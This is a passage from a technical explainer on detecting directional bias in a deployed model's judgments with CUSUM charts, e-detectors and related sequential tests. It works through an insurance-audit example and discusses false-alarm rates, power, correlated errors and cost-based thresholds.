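Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found that estimating the mean from even 1,000 past readings substantially affected false alarms. Their remedy is to raise the threshold. A computer draws many artificial samples from the past data, estimates the baseline from each and calculates how much the resulting false-alarm rates vary. The operator can then choose a threshold that keeps the ARL above a required value with, say, 90% probability. In their simulations, this delayed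 detection only modestly.

Resampling also helps when the errors don't follow a bell curve, as on a scale that stops at 0 and 10. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) sets thresholds from resampled past errors and varies them with the time since the chart was last at zero. If the baseline differs between kinds of item, the operator can subtract a separate baseline for each kind, which also adjusts for changes in the mix of items.

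Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, prefer a *self-starting* chart, which updates its estimates of the mean and standard deviation after every reading. It can begin after as few as three readings, and its false-alarm ARL exactly matches the intended value if errors are independent and normally distributed. Critics had objected that two users with different early readings would get different false-alarm rates. Lombard and Hawkins reply that these differences average out if each user collects fresh starting data after every alarm, but Gandy and Kvaløy point out that users usually keep the old estimates, in which case the differences persist.

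The self-starting chart has a more serious weakness for a newly released model. It can't detect a bias that was present from the first audit, and if a bias begins soon afterwards, the chart gradually absorbs it into its estimate of the mean. Only a comparison with zero, or with a baseline from before the change, would reveal either bias.

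## How can a monitor be checked constantly without raising false alarms?

An operator can check for bias after every audit, provided that the limit on false alarms covers all the checks together. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%. An *e-detector* instead limits how often false alarms occur. Unlike the calculations for the CUSUM chart, neither method assumes that the data follow a bell curve or that their standard deviation is known, but both usually take longer to detect bias.

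### Why a repeated test eventually alarms

Suppose that after each audit the operator pools all the audits so far and raises an alarm if the mean signed error is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the model is unbiased and its errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance of a false alarm is 5% for a single test, but with repeated testing it rises to about 25% within 20 audits, 37% within 100 and 53% within 1,000.

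If a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is repeated indefinitely as audits accumulate, a false alarm is certain. The total error over the first 100 audits has only a tenth of the standard deviation of the total error over 10,000, so the tests at those two points are almost independent. A test at 1,000,000 audits is almost independent of both. There is no limit to the number of such tests, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

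Statisticians have warned since at least the 1940s against testing data repeatedly until a result is significant, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. Frank Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Still, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists surveyed admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Monitoring systems can have the same fault. A rolling test in *Who Drifted* (2026) raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams.

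One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among all the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tried this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, with shares that shrink as the square of the check's number. The thousandth check then gets a false-alarm chance of about 3 in 100 million, so the mean has to be about 5.5 standard errors from zero to raise an alarm. This correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores how much successive tests overlap. In their simulations, a method based on betting gave tighter limits and still kept false alarms below the chosen level.

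### Betting against an unchanged model

Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is biased. After each audit, the wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × (signed error − baseline))

The operator must choose each bet before seeing the error, but can base it on earlier errors. On a scale from 0 to 10, signed errors lie between −10 and +10, so with a baseline of zero, any bet between −0.1 and +0.1 keeps the wealth from becoming negative. A negative bet gains when the model understates risk, and a positive bet gains when it overstates risk.

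If the mean signed error equals the baseline, the multiplier averages exactly 1 whatever the shape or spread of the errors, so the gambler can't expect to make money. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then guarantees that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20. In a fair game, no stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above 1. Wealth is never negative, so if the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, the expected wealth would exceed 1. The 5% limit therefore applies to all checks combined, past and future.

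The table applies bets of −0.1 and +0.1 to the eight audits used earlier for the tracking signals and the CUSUM chart.

| Audit | Signed error | Multiplier, bet −0.1 | Wealth, bet −0.1 | Multiplier, bet +0.1 | Wealth, bet +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | +2 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.3 | 1.14 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
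| 5 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.37 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 6 | +1 | 0.9 | 1.24 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| 7 | −3 | 1.3 | 1.61 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| 8 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.93 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

The bet on understated risk has nearly doubled the starting stake, which is weak evidence. Running both bets adds their false alarms, as with a pair of CUSUM charts, so limiting the pair's chance of a false alarm to 5% requires a threshold of 40 for each bet.

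Detection time can be estimated with natural logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. The logarithm of 1 + *x* is roughly *x* − *x*² ÷ 2. With a bias of −0.5 and a bet of −0.1, *x* averages 0.05, and *x*² averages 0.01 × (2.0² + 0.5²), or 0.0425. The logarithm of the wealth therefore grows by about 0.05 − 0.021, or 0.029, per audit. Including the smaller terms gives 0.0295 for normally distributed errors. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 100 audits, or five days. Reaching a threshold of 40 takes about 125 audits.

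### Restarting the bets

These figures are for a bias that is present from the first audit. The wealth typically falls while the model is unbiased, as a CUSUM chart without a restart does. If a half-point bias began after 1,000 unbiased audits, the wealth would take more than 800 further audits to reach 20.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) solve this problem in *E-detectors* by giving the gambler a new unit of money at every audit. Each unit starts a separate series of bets, so one series always begins at the true date of the change. The operator can track either the largest of these wealths or their sum, and doesn't have to store every series:

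largest wealth = multiplier × max(previous largest wealth, 1)

total wealth = multiplier × (previous total + 1)

Using the largest wealth gives a CUSUM-type e-detector, which restarts much like Page's chart, and using the total gives a *Shiryaev–Roberts* e-detector. For the bet of −0.1, the largest wealth after the eight audits in the table is 2.19 and the total is 13.40. The total is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gambler has put in eight units and would expect to have eight if nothing had changed.

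In a fair game, the expected total when the gambler stops can't exceed the expected number of units put in. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1,000, the gambler must therefore have put in at least 1,000 units on average. At one unit per audit, the average run length (ARL) between false alarms is at least 1,000 audits. The largest wealth never exceeds the total, so using it instead with the same threshold gives at least the same protection.

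### Limiting the chance or the frequency of false alarms

An e-process with a threshold of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An e-detector with a threshold of 1,000 will eventually raise one, but on average only after at least 1,000 audits. An operator can usually accept an occasional false alarm if it takes an afternoon to investigate, but if an alarm automatically withdraws the model, the e-process's stricter limit may be worth a longer delay in detecting real bias.

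A monitor can have a high average run length (ARL), the average number of audits before a false alarm, and still have a high risk of early false alarms. For example, a rule that alarms at the first audit half the time and otherwise waits for 2,000 audits has an ARL of about 1,000. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that e-detectors limit this risk. Their chance of a false alarm within the first *t* audits is at most *t* divided by the threshold, so with a threshold of 1,000 it is at most 5% in the first 50 audits.

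Restarted bets can also keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. Shin and colleagues do this by dividing one unit of money among all possible starting dates. Later bets begin with less, so later changes take longer to detect. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses weights that give a bet starting after 1,000 audits about 1/100,000 of the unit. That bet has to grow about two-million-fold to raise an alarm by itself, which takes about 490 audits in the running example. Bets that start on nearby dates add to the total, so the alarm comes somewhat sooner.

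### What the guarantee costs

In the running example, a one-sided CUSUM chart that raises one false alarm per 1,000 audits takes 83 audits to detect the half-point bias. A CUSUM-type e-detector with a threshold of 1,000 takes about 220 audits, or eleven days.

The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, and dividing it by the growth of 0.0295 per audit gives a delay of 234 audits. Restarting the wealth at 1 limits early losses, which shortens the delay slightly. Siegmund's formula from the previous section accounts for this when the logarithm of the wealth replaces the chart's sum. With a mean step of 0.0295 and a standard deviation of 0.20, it gives 219 audits. As a check, a general upper bound by Shin and colleagues gives about 280. Bets larger than 0.1 would shorten the delay to about 200 audits, but a very large error could then make the wealth negative.

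The e-detector is slower than Page's chart mostly because its threshold is higher. If the errors are known to be normal, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows by 0.031 per audit, hardly faster than the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. But Page's chart raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches about 27, while the e-detector raises one when the wealth reaches 1,000. The lower threshold is safe only if the operator knows how often an unbiased model's errors would push the ratio that high. With normal errors, the CUSUM-type e-detector would raise a false alarm only about once in 50,000 audits, much less often than the operator was willing to accept.

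The Shiryaev–Roberts type detects the half-point bias sooner, after about 110 audits with the same threshold of 1,000, by a similar approximation. Shin and colleagues recommend it when the operator can't calculate a lower threshold, because it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM type. In their basketball example, both types were used to detect an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers' points difference per game. The Shiryaev–Roberts type raised the alarm in March 2015, eleven months before the CUSUM type.

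Some delay in detecting a bias is unavoidable. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) derives the shortest possible delay as false alarms become rarer, and gives a detector that attains it when the data are bounded. In the running example, this result implies that detection takes about 6% more audits when only the bounds on the errors are known, rather than their exact distribution. That figure is a limit for very rare false alarms and doesn't give the exact delay at one false alarm per 1,000 audits.

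The figures so far also assume a well-chosen bet. With a bet of −0.05 instead of −0.1, the CUSUM-type e-detector would take about 340 audits to raise an alarm. An operator who doesn't know how large a bias to expect can run several bets and average their wealths, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. If ten bets get equal shares, the best one's wealth has to grow ten times as much to raise the alarm alone, which adds at most about 80 audits.

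Shin and colleagues tested such a mixture on simulated yes-or-no data in which the rate of "yes" rose from 50% to 60%. A CUSUM chart designed for exactly these rates had a worst-case average delay of 91 observations. The Shiryaev–Roberts mixture was designed for any new rate between 51% and 99%, yet it detected late changes faster than the chart did.

### When the baseline is unknown

Saha and Ramdas published a method in July 2026 that doesn't need the baseline or the direction that the bets above require. It runs restarted bets against every possible constant baseline and raises an alarm only when the total wealth against each of them has passed the threshold, so there is no alarm if some baseline still fits the whole record.

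In a simulation with a threshold of 1,000, the mean error changed after 500 observations. The method took an average of 17 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 28 for an earlier method based on repeated confidence limits. Measured in standard deviations, the smallest shift tested was four times as large as the half-point bias in the running example, so detecting that bias would take far longer.

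Like the self-starting chart, this method can't detect a bias that was present from the first audit. Saha and Ramdas also prove a limit on detecting early changes. Suppose an operator doesn't know the baseline and accepts at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the half-point bias begins after the first 20 audits, no method can have more than a 44% chance of ever detecting it.

### Ignoring harmless changes

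With enough audits, any of these methods could raise an alarm over a bias too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas build a tolerance into the test. They use examples from before release to calculate an upper limit on the model's normal average loss, which can be any bounded measure of error. During deployment, they calculate a lower limit on the average loss that is valid at every check. They raise an alarm only when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance.

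This method allows for uncertainty in the baseline. In one simulation, 1,000 examples gave an upper limit about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower limit during deployment had to be about 7.5 points above the measured rate to raise an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a digit-recognition model on distorted images, with a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them didn't consistently raise an alarm, but moving the digits within the image did, though a person might consider that the least harmful change.

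For directional bias, an operator who accepts an understatement of up to 0.1 points can move the bet's baseline to −0.1. Under the half-point bias, this cuts the wealth's growth rate from 0.030 to about 0.020 per audit, so detection takes about 50% longer.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also have a version for changing data, which monitors the average loss since the start. A bias that appears late has little effect on that average at first, so they suggest starting a new test at every observation if the aim is to detect a change.

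*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) ranks each new error among errors from a reference set. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler bets that some ranks will appear too often. A second monitor looks only at the inputs. When it detects a shift, the method gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs, so that a mild shift doesn't raise an alarm. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, either the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed or the new inputs are too unlike the reference cases for reweighting to work.

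Prinster and colleagues compared their method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's on three datasets. The table gives the average number of observations needed to detect a harmful change.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | WATCH, ARL of 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
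| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast as the competing method when both limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm. When both limited the frequency of false alarms instead, WATCH was clearly faster on only one dataset. Part of its advantage may come from using the size of each error, while the competing method counted only how often a prediction interval missed the true value.

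To detect directional bias, an operator would have to adapt WATCH to rank signed errors, because it commonly ranks errors by absolute size, which discards their direction. The reweighting can also hide a bias that matters. If a growing share of flood claims makes the insurance model's mean signed error more negative, WATCH may treat the larger errors as normal for the new mix.

### What can still cause false alarms

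The betting guarantee holds even if the spread of the errors changes. A wider spread makes a CUSUM chart raise false alarms more often, but an e-detector with a threshold of 1,000 would still average at least 1,000 audits between false alarms. But the guarantee requires a correct baseline. If the true mean is −0.1 but the operator uses zero, the chance that the bet on understated risk ever reaches 20 rises from at most 5% to about 20%.

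The audited judgments also have to be a random sample of all the judgments. If staff choose items whose ratings look too low, the audited errors will average below zero even when the model's errors as a whole don't. Methods that reduce the number of audits by using a cheaper model's ratings of the other items still need this random sample.

Finally, when nothing has changed, the expected value of the next error must equal the baseline, whatever the earlier errors were. This condition is weaker than independence, but a reviewer who is unusually strict for a whole day can violate it. After a few audits, the gambler could predict that the rest of the day's errors would be mostly negative, and make money even though the model hadn't changed. Assigning each item to a randomly chosen reviewer helps, because one person's strictness then no longer affects a whole run of audits.

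## How many audits does detection take, and how many false alarms come with it?

In the running example, a CUSUM chart takes an average of 83 audits to detect the half-point bias if the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 audits, and 153 if the operator accepts only one per 10,000. Monitoring several criteria or groups worsens this trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms, as do errors that are correlated in time. The right balance depends on how the harm from a day of undetected bias compares with the effort of an investigation.

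### How many audits a single test needs

The simplest case is one test on a fixed number of audits. Its *power* is the chance that it detects a bias of a given size. Suppose the operator tests for understated risk and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The test then raises an alarm if the mean signed error is more than 1.645 standard errors below zero. For 80% power, the true mean has to be another 0.842 standard errors lower, or 2.487 in total. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so the number of audits is

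*n* = (2.487 ÷ standardized shift)²

| Bias, in points | Standardized shift | Audits for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.05 | 2,474 |
| −0.25 | 0.125 | 396 |
| −0.50 | 0.25 | 99 |
| −1.00 | 0.5 | 25 |
| −2.00 | 1.0 | 7 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many audits. At twenty audits a day, testing for the half-point bias takes five days, and testing for a bias of −0.1 takes four months. Testing for the half-point bias requires 137 audits for 90% power, or 126 for 80% power if the test is for bias in either direction.

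Reducing the noise also reduces the number of audits needed, in proportion to the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation fell from 2.0 to 1.5, detecting the half-point bias would take 56 audits instead of 99. An operator might reduce the noise by having two people rate each item, or by using a cheaper model's ratings of the unaudited items to adjust the estimate.

The figure of 99 assumes that the change happened before the first audit in the test. If an operator tests successive blocks of 99 audits, the change will usually fall inside a block, and the audits before it will dilute the bias. The average delay is then about 127 audits, with one false alarm per 1,980 audits. A CUSUM chart with the same false-alarm rate takes 103 audits to detect the change, even from its worst starting point.

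### What rarer false alarms cost

The table below gives the average number of audits that one-sided CUSUM charts take to detect a shift, calculated with Siegmund's formula. Each chart's allowance is half the shift it is designed to detect.

| Chart designed for a shift of | Actual shift | One false alarm per 1,000 audits | One per 10,000 | One per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 83 | 153 | 226 |
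| 0.25 | 1.0 | 16 | 26 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 95 | 204 | 356 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 147 | 524 | 1,738 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

In the first row, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 70 to 73 audits to the delay. According to *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017), when false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay is approximately the natural logarithm of the false-alarm interval, divided by the average evidence per observation. For normal errors, that evidence is half the square of the standardized shift, which is 0.031 here. Each tenfold increase in the interval therefore eventually adds about 74 audits, which is the natural logarithm of 10 (2.3) divided by 0.031.

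The rule fails for shifts smaller than the allowance. The chart designed for a shift of 1.0 has an allowance of 0.5, and its delay in detecting a shift of 0.25 more than triples each time false alarms become ten times rarer. Bourazas notes that 0.5 is a common default for the allowance. An operator who used that default would need 147 audits instead of 83 to detect the half-point bias, and would detect a two-point bias only six audits sooner.

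An operator who doesn't know what size of bias to expect could design the chart for a shift of 0.5. At one false alarm per 1,000 audits, this chart detects the small shift only 12 audits later, and the large shift two audits later, than the best chart for each. This advantage shrinks as false alarms become rarer.

The formula is also accurate at larger allowances. For an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, tables from the software company SAS give one false alarm per 931 readings, and delays of 141.7 readings for a shift of 0.25 and 10.4 for a shift of 1.0. The formula gives 938, 141.9 and 10.3. For an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 6, the tables' one-sided false-alarm interval of 350.80 appears to be a misprint for 250.80, which is twice the two-sided interval of 125.40.

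These delays are averages, and individual delays vary widely. If we treat the chart's sum as a continuous random walk, the median delay for the half-point bias in the running example is about 70 audits, and about one delay in ten is longer than 150.

The operator also needs to know how many alarms are real. At twenty audits a day, a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 audits produces about seven false alarms a year. If the model develops a half-point bias once a year, only about one alarm in eight is real. At one false alarm per 10,000 audits, more than half are real, but detection takes three and a half days longer.

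### Several criteria on the same items

Suppose reviewers score each audited claim on ten criteria, such as injury, fraud and legal risk, and the operator keeps a separate chart for each criterion. If each chart gives one false alarm per 1,000 audits, the ten together give one per 100, or one every five days.

The operator can restore the overall rate of one false alarm per 1,000 audits by raising the thresholds until each of the ten charts gives one per 10,000. Detecting a half-point bias on one criterion then takes 153 audits instead of 83. Monitoring every criterion in both directions requires twenty charts and raises the delay to 174 audits.

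Errors on different criteria are often correlated, for example when a reviewer misreads a claim and marks it down on all of them. Several charts may then give false alarms together, so the operator has fewer separate false alarms to investigate. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the charts is still safe, but stricter than necessary.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a similar correction for AI agents. Their system compares recent transaction outcomes and tool calls with past patterns and divides the permitted false-positive rate between the two comparisons. They leave quantitative tests to later work.

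If the model becomes more lenient on every criterion at once, a chart of the average score can detect the change much sooner. With a standard deviation of 2.0 on each criterion and independent errors, the average of ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.63. Detecting a half-point bias on all ten then takes about 15 audits, with one false alarm per 1,000 audits. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead, detection takes about 55 audits. The operator still needs the separate charts, because the chart of averages doesn't show which criterion changed and averaging dilutes a bias confined to one criterion.

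Limiting how often alarms occur does not limit the share of them that are false. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), giving each chart a fixed average run length (ARL) approximately limits the number of false alarms across all charts in a given period. But Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) that no method with a finite ARL can keep the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported changes that are false, below 100% in every situation. If no chart's model has changed and the operator stops at the first alarm, every reported change is false, however long that alarm took to occur.

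Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead limit the ratio of the false discovery rate to the expected length of monitoring. For example, if the limit is 0.0001 per audit and an operator's stopping rule takes at most 1,000 audits on average, the false discovery rate is at most 10%. If nothing has changed, the same limit guarantees an average of at least 10,000 audits before the first false alarm.

One of their methods applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries, to e-detectors. It requires less evidence from each e-detector when several point to a change. With ten e-detectors and a limit of 0.001 per audit, an e-detector must reach 10,000 if it is the only one showing evidence, but only 2,000 if five show evidence together. In simulations with fixed dates of change, this method reported more real changes, and sooner, than a CUSUM method with thresholds adjusted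 for time.

### Several groups sharing the audits

Separate charts for groups of items don't raise the overall false alarm rate, but each chart gets fewer audits, because each audited item belongs to only one group. Suppose claims fall into ten equally common types, so each type's chart gets two of the day's twenty audits. If each chart gives one false alarm per 1,000 of its own audits, it gives one per 10,000 audits overall. The ten charts together then give one per 1,000, the same as a single chart for all claims.

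A half-point bias confined to one type of claim takes 83 audits of that type to detect, which means about 830 audits in total, or six weeks. By then the model has understated total risk by about 2,100 points. A half-point bias in all claims would produce the same total in the four days the operator takes to detect it, but here the whole understatement falls on one type of claim.

A single chart for all claims would be worse. The half-point bias in one type moves the overall mean by only 0.05 points and shortens the chart's average interval between alarms from 1,000 audits to about 680, so the operator would have almost no way to recognize the bias. If one group matters more than the rest, giving it ten of the twenty daily audits would cut its detection delay to about eight days but lengthen the delay for the other groups. The operator would then have to weight each group by its share of all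 claims when calculating the overall mean.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show how little a test can detect in small groups. They audited models that predict disease risk for synthetic patients and compared error rates between groups. For a single test with 80% power and a two-sided 5% level, they estimated the smallest detectable gap as

2.80 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is a typical rate, which they set at 0.30, and *n* is the number of patients in the smallest group who had the disease. When they divided patients by race, the smallest group had only about nine such patients, so the smallest detectable gap was 60 percentage points. When they divided patients by age, the smallest detectable gap was 33 points. The observed gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but with such a high detection threshold, the lack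 of significance was no evidence that the model treated the age groups alike.

### When errors are correlated in time

The calculated false-alarm rates assume independent errors, and even a weak correlation can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose one reviewer works each day, and the reviewers' strictness varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, while the overall standard deviation of the signed errors stays at 2.0. The correlation between two errors on the same day is only 0.05, but the standard deviation of the daily mean rises from 0.45 to 0.62, and the chart gives a false alarm roughly every 11 days instead of every 50.

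Other kinds of monitoring have the same problem. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) simulated a Hotelling chart, which monitors several measurements at once. The chart was designed to give one false alarm per 370 readings, but false alarms became more frequent as the correlation increased. *Statistical process control of mortality series* reports that monthly death rates in intensive-care units in Australia and New Zealand stayed correlated over periods of up to 24 months.

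The simplest way to handle differences between days is to chart the daily mean instead of each audit and estimate its standard deviation from past daily means. If errors are independent, the half-point bias still takes about four days to detect. With the variation in strictness described above, bringing false alarms back to one per 50 days raises the delay to about 6.4 days.

If each error carries over part of the previous one, the usual remedy is to chart the *residuals*, the differences between actual and predicted errors. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that when only the mean changes and the carry-over is known and constant, the residuals follow the ordinary model for independent errors. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* uses a similar method, estimating the carry-over from past data before charting.

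Charting the residuals restores the false-alarm rate but makes a lasting bias slower to detect. If 20% of each error's deviation carries over to the next, an uncorrected chart gives a false alarm roughly every 370 audits instead of every 1,000. In the residuals, the half-point bias shrinks to 0.4 points while the standard deviation is still 1.96, so detecting the bias takes about 109 audits instead of 83.

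The operator can also keep the original errors and raise the threshold. *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation* provides design tables for this, including tables for processes observed with measurement error. Audits of a model have this kind of measurement error when reviewers make mistakes.

### Trade-offs in published simulations

Three studies from 2026 tested monitors designed to detect changes in AI or machine-learning systems. All three simulated the changes, so their figures measure how the monitors perform but not how often deployed models drift.

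Roy and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to track a gap in error rates between patients on Medicaid or without insurance and patients with commercial insurance. They ran it 48 times, once for each of 16 diseases in each of three randomly generated populations. Each reading covered 1,200 patients. At the twentieth reading, they lowered the model's risk scores for the disadvantaged group so that it missed more cases. They set the alarm threshold at four, six or eight standard deviations of the baseline readings.

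| Threshold, in standard deviations | Changes detected, of 48 | Mean delay when detected, in readings | False alarms | Readings per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

The delays exclude changes the chart missed, which makes the higher thresholds look faster than they are. Even so, doubling the threshold made false alarms one-fifth as frequent, and the chart missed only three more changes.

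The population affected detection errors more than the disease did. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one population and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend no default threshold and advise operators to calibrate one on their own data.

The short baseline probably contributed to these differences. Each run's baseline came from only eight readings, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If those readings were independent, the standard error of the baseline was about 0.018, more than three times the chart's allowance of 0.005. An error of that size could cause false alarms or hide part of a real change.

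Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated a fraud-detection model that started to decline more transactions from one group of customers. The share of legitimate transactions it wrongly declined rose from 11% to 25% for that group and fell from 11% to 5% for the other. The overall decline rate stayed the same.

Their monitor used the last 20 batches of 1,000 transactions to calculate a statistic that falls when the model becomes more confident in its wrong decisions. It raised an alarm when the statistic was a chosen number of standard deviations below its earlier mean. With 30 simulations per setting, raising that number from three to four increased the mean detection delay from 17.9 to 35.1 batches. At five standard deviations, the monitor failed to detect one in five changes within 200 batches and took an average of 82.7 batches to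 detect the others.

The delay grew so fast because the monitor kept only a fixed window of data. In the run that Aldridge and Krawciw describe in detail, the change lowered the statistic by about four standard deviations, so it could reach a limit of five only through a chance fluctuation. A CUSUM chart would have kept accumulating evidence as long as the change exceeded its allowance.

With a threshold of three standard deviations, 0.4% of batches in a separate period without a change triggered false alarms. With a threshold of four, none did, but 3,000 batches with overlapping windows are too few to show how rare false alarms would be over several years. Aldridge and Krawciw chose three for fraud detection, where a missed change could violate fair-lending law, and four for their trading example, where they judged the consequences less serious.

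*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026) tested its CUSUM chart on 21 combinations of a model and a dataset. The chart flagged nine within two readings of deployment because their gap between groups was above the accepted limit from the start. It flagged another five seven or eight readings after a simulated worsening began, and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose to about 0.13, above the chart's tolerance of 0.11, but the simulation ended before the excess had built up enough to trigger a flag. The study doesn't report the interval between false alarms, so an operator can't use it to judge whether a lower threshold would have been worthwhile.

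### Choosing a threshold by cost

The threshold should balance the costs of false alarms and delayed detection. SAS's guide calls this the economic design of a chart, which minimizes its long-run average cost. The operator needs estimates of what a day of undetected bias costs, what an investigation costs and how often the model really changes.

Suppose the insurer expects a half-point bias once a year, runs twenty audits a day, and uses a one-sided chart designed for a bias of that size. Each investigation costs $3,000. The table gives the expected combined yearly cost of false alarms and delayed detection if the bias costs $2,000 or $20,000 a day in misdirected claims.

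| Audits per false alarm | False alarms a year | Days to detect the bias | Yearly cost if bias costs $2,000 a day | Yearly cost if bias costs $20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 24 | 2.6 | $78,000 | $125,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 4.2 | $30,000 | $105,000 |
| 3,000 | 2.4 | 5.8 | $19,000 | $123,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 7.6 | $17,000 | $155,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 9.4 | $19,000 | $188,000 |

For the cheaper bias, the best false-alarm interval is about 7,000 audits, which corresponds to a threshold of 20.5. For the more expensive bias, it is about 800 audits, with a threshold near 12.4. Costs change slowly around these values, so the operator doesn't need precise estimates. With the cheaper bias, any interval from 3,000 to 30,000 audits costs at most about $2,000 a year more than the best one.

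A simple formula gives nearly the same answers. Increasing the false-alarm interval by 1% adds about 0.016 days to the delay and saves 1% of the yearly cost of false alarms. The two effects balance when

false-alarm interval = audits per year × cost of an investigation ÷ (1.6 × cost of a day's bias × changes per year)

For the cheaper bias, this is 7,300 × $3,000 ÷ (1.6 × $2,000), or about 6,800 audits. The 1.6 is specific to this example and equals 2 ÷ (the square of the standardized shift × the number of audits a day).

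The frequency of real changes is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the half-point bias occurred only once in five years, the best interval would be five times as long. An operator with no record of past changes can calculate the interval for several plausible frequencies and see how much the cost differs.

Staff may also be unable to investigate as many alarms as the calculation allows. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that large numbers of alerts create substantial work for the people who check them, and that balancing sensitivity against that work may become harder as AI systems grow. If the insurer's team has time for only four false alarms a year, the interval between false alarms must be at least 1,825 audits. Detecting the expensive bias then takes five days, and the yearly cost is about $113,000, about $8,000 more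 than at the best threshold. The insurer could compare that extra $8,000 with the cost of more staff time.

More audits would also shorten the delay. With the expensive bias, doubling the audits to forty a day while keeping about seven false alarms a year would cut detection time from 4.2 days to 2.6. This would save about $32,000 a year but require 7,300 extra audits, so it would be worthwhile only if each audit cost less than about $4.30. With the cheaper bias, starting from one false alarm per 10,000 audits, doubling the audits would save only about $6,500 a year, or 90 cents per extra audit.

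## What if true answers are few, late or unrepresentative?

An operator with few reference values can still measure directional bias if every item has a known chance of being audited and reviewers can't see the model's rating. A second model can reduce the number of audits needed. Monitoring without any reference values can reveal some changes, but it can't show that a model is unbiased.

### Where reference values come from

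| Source | Cost | Delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome, such as the final cost of a claim | Low if records exist | Weeks to years | Actions taken because of the judgment can change the outcome |
| Automatic test, such as a program's test suite | Low once someone has written it | Seconds to hours | It passes faults that it doesn't check for |
| Human rating | High | Hours to days | Reviewers are noisy and have biases of their own |

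Some tasks have recorded outcomes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator built from 1,414,006 patients, whose deaths and complications were already on file. A paragraph of medical advice has no such record, so clinicians have to read and judge it, and they may disagree. In one audit of 124 urology consultations, three specialists applied the same guidelines but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which specialist's judgments were used as the reference.

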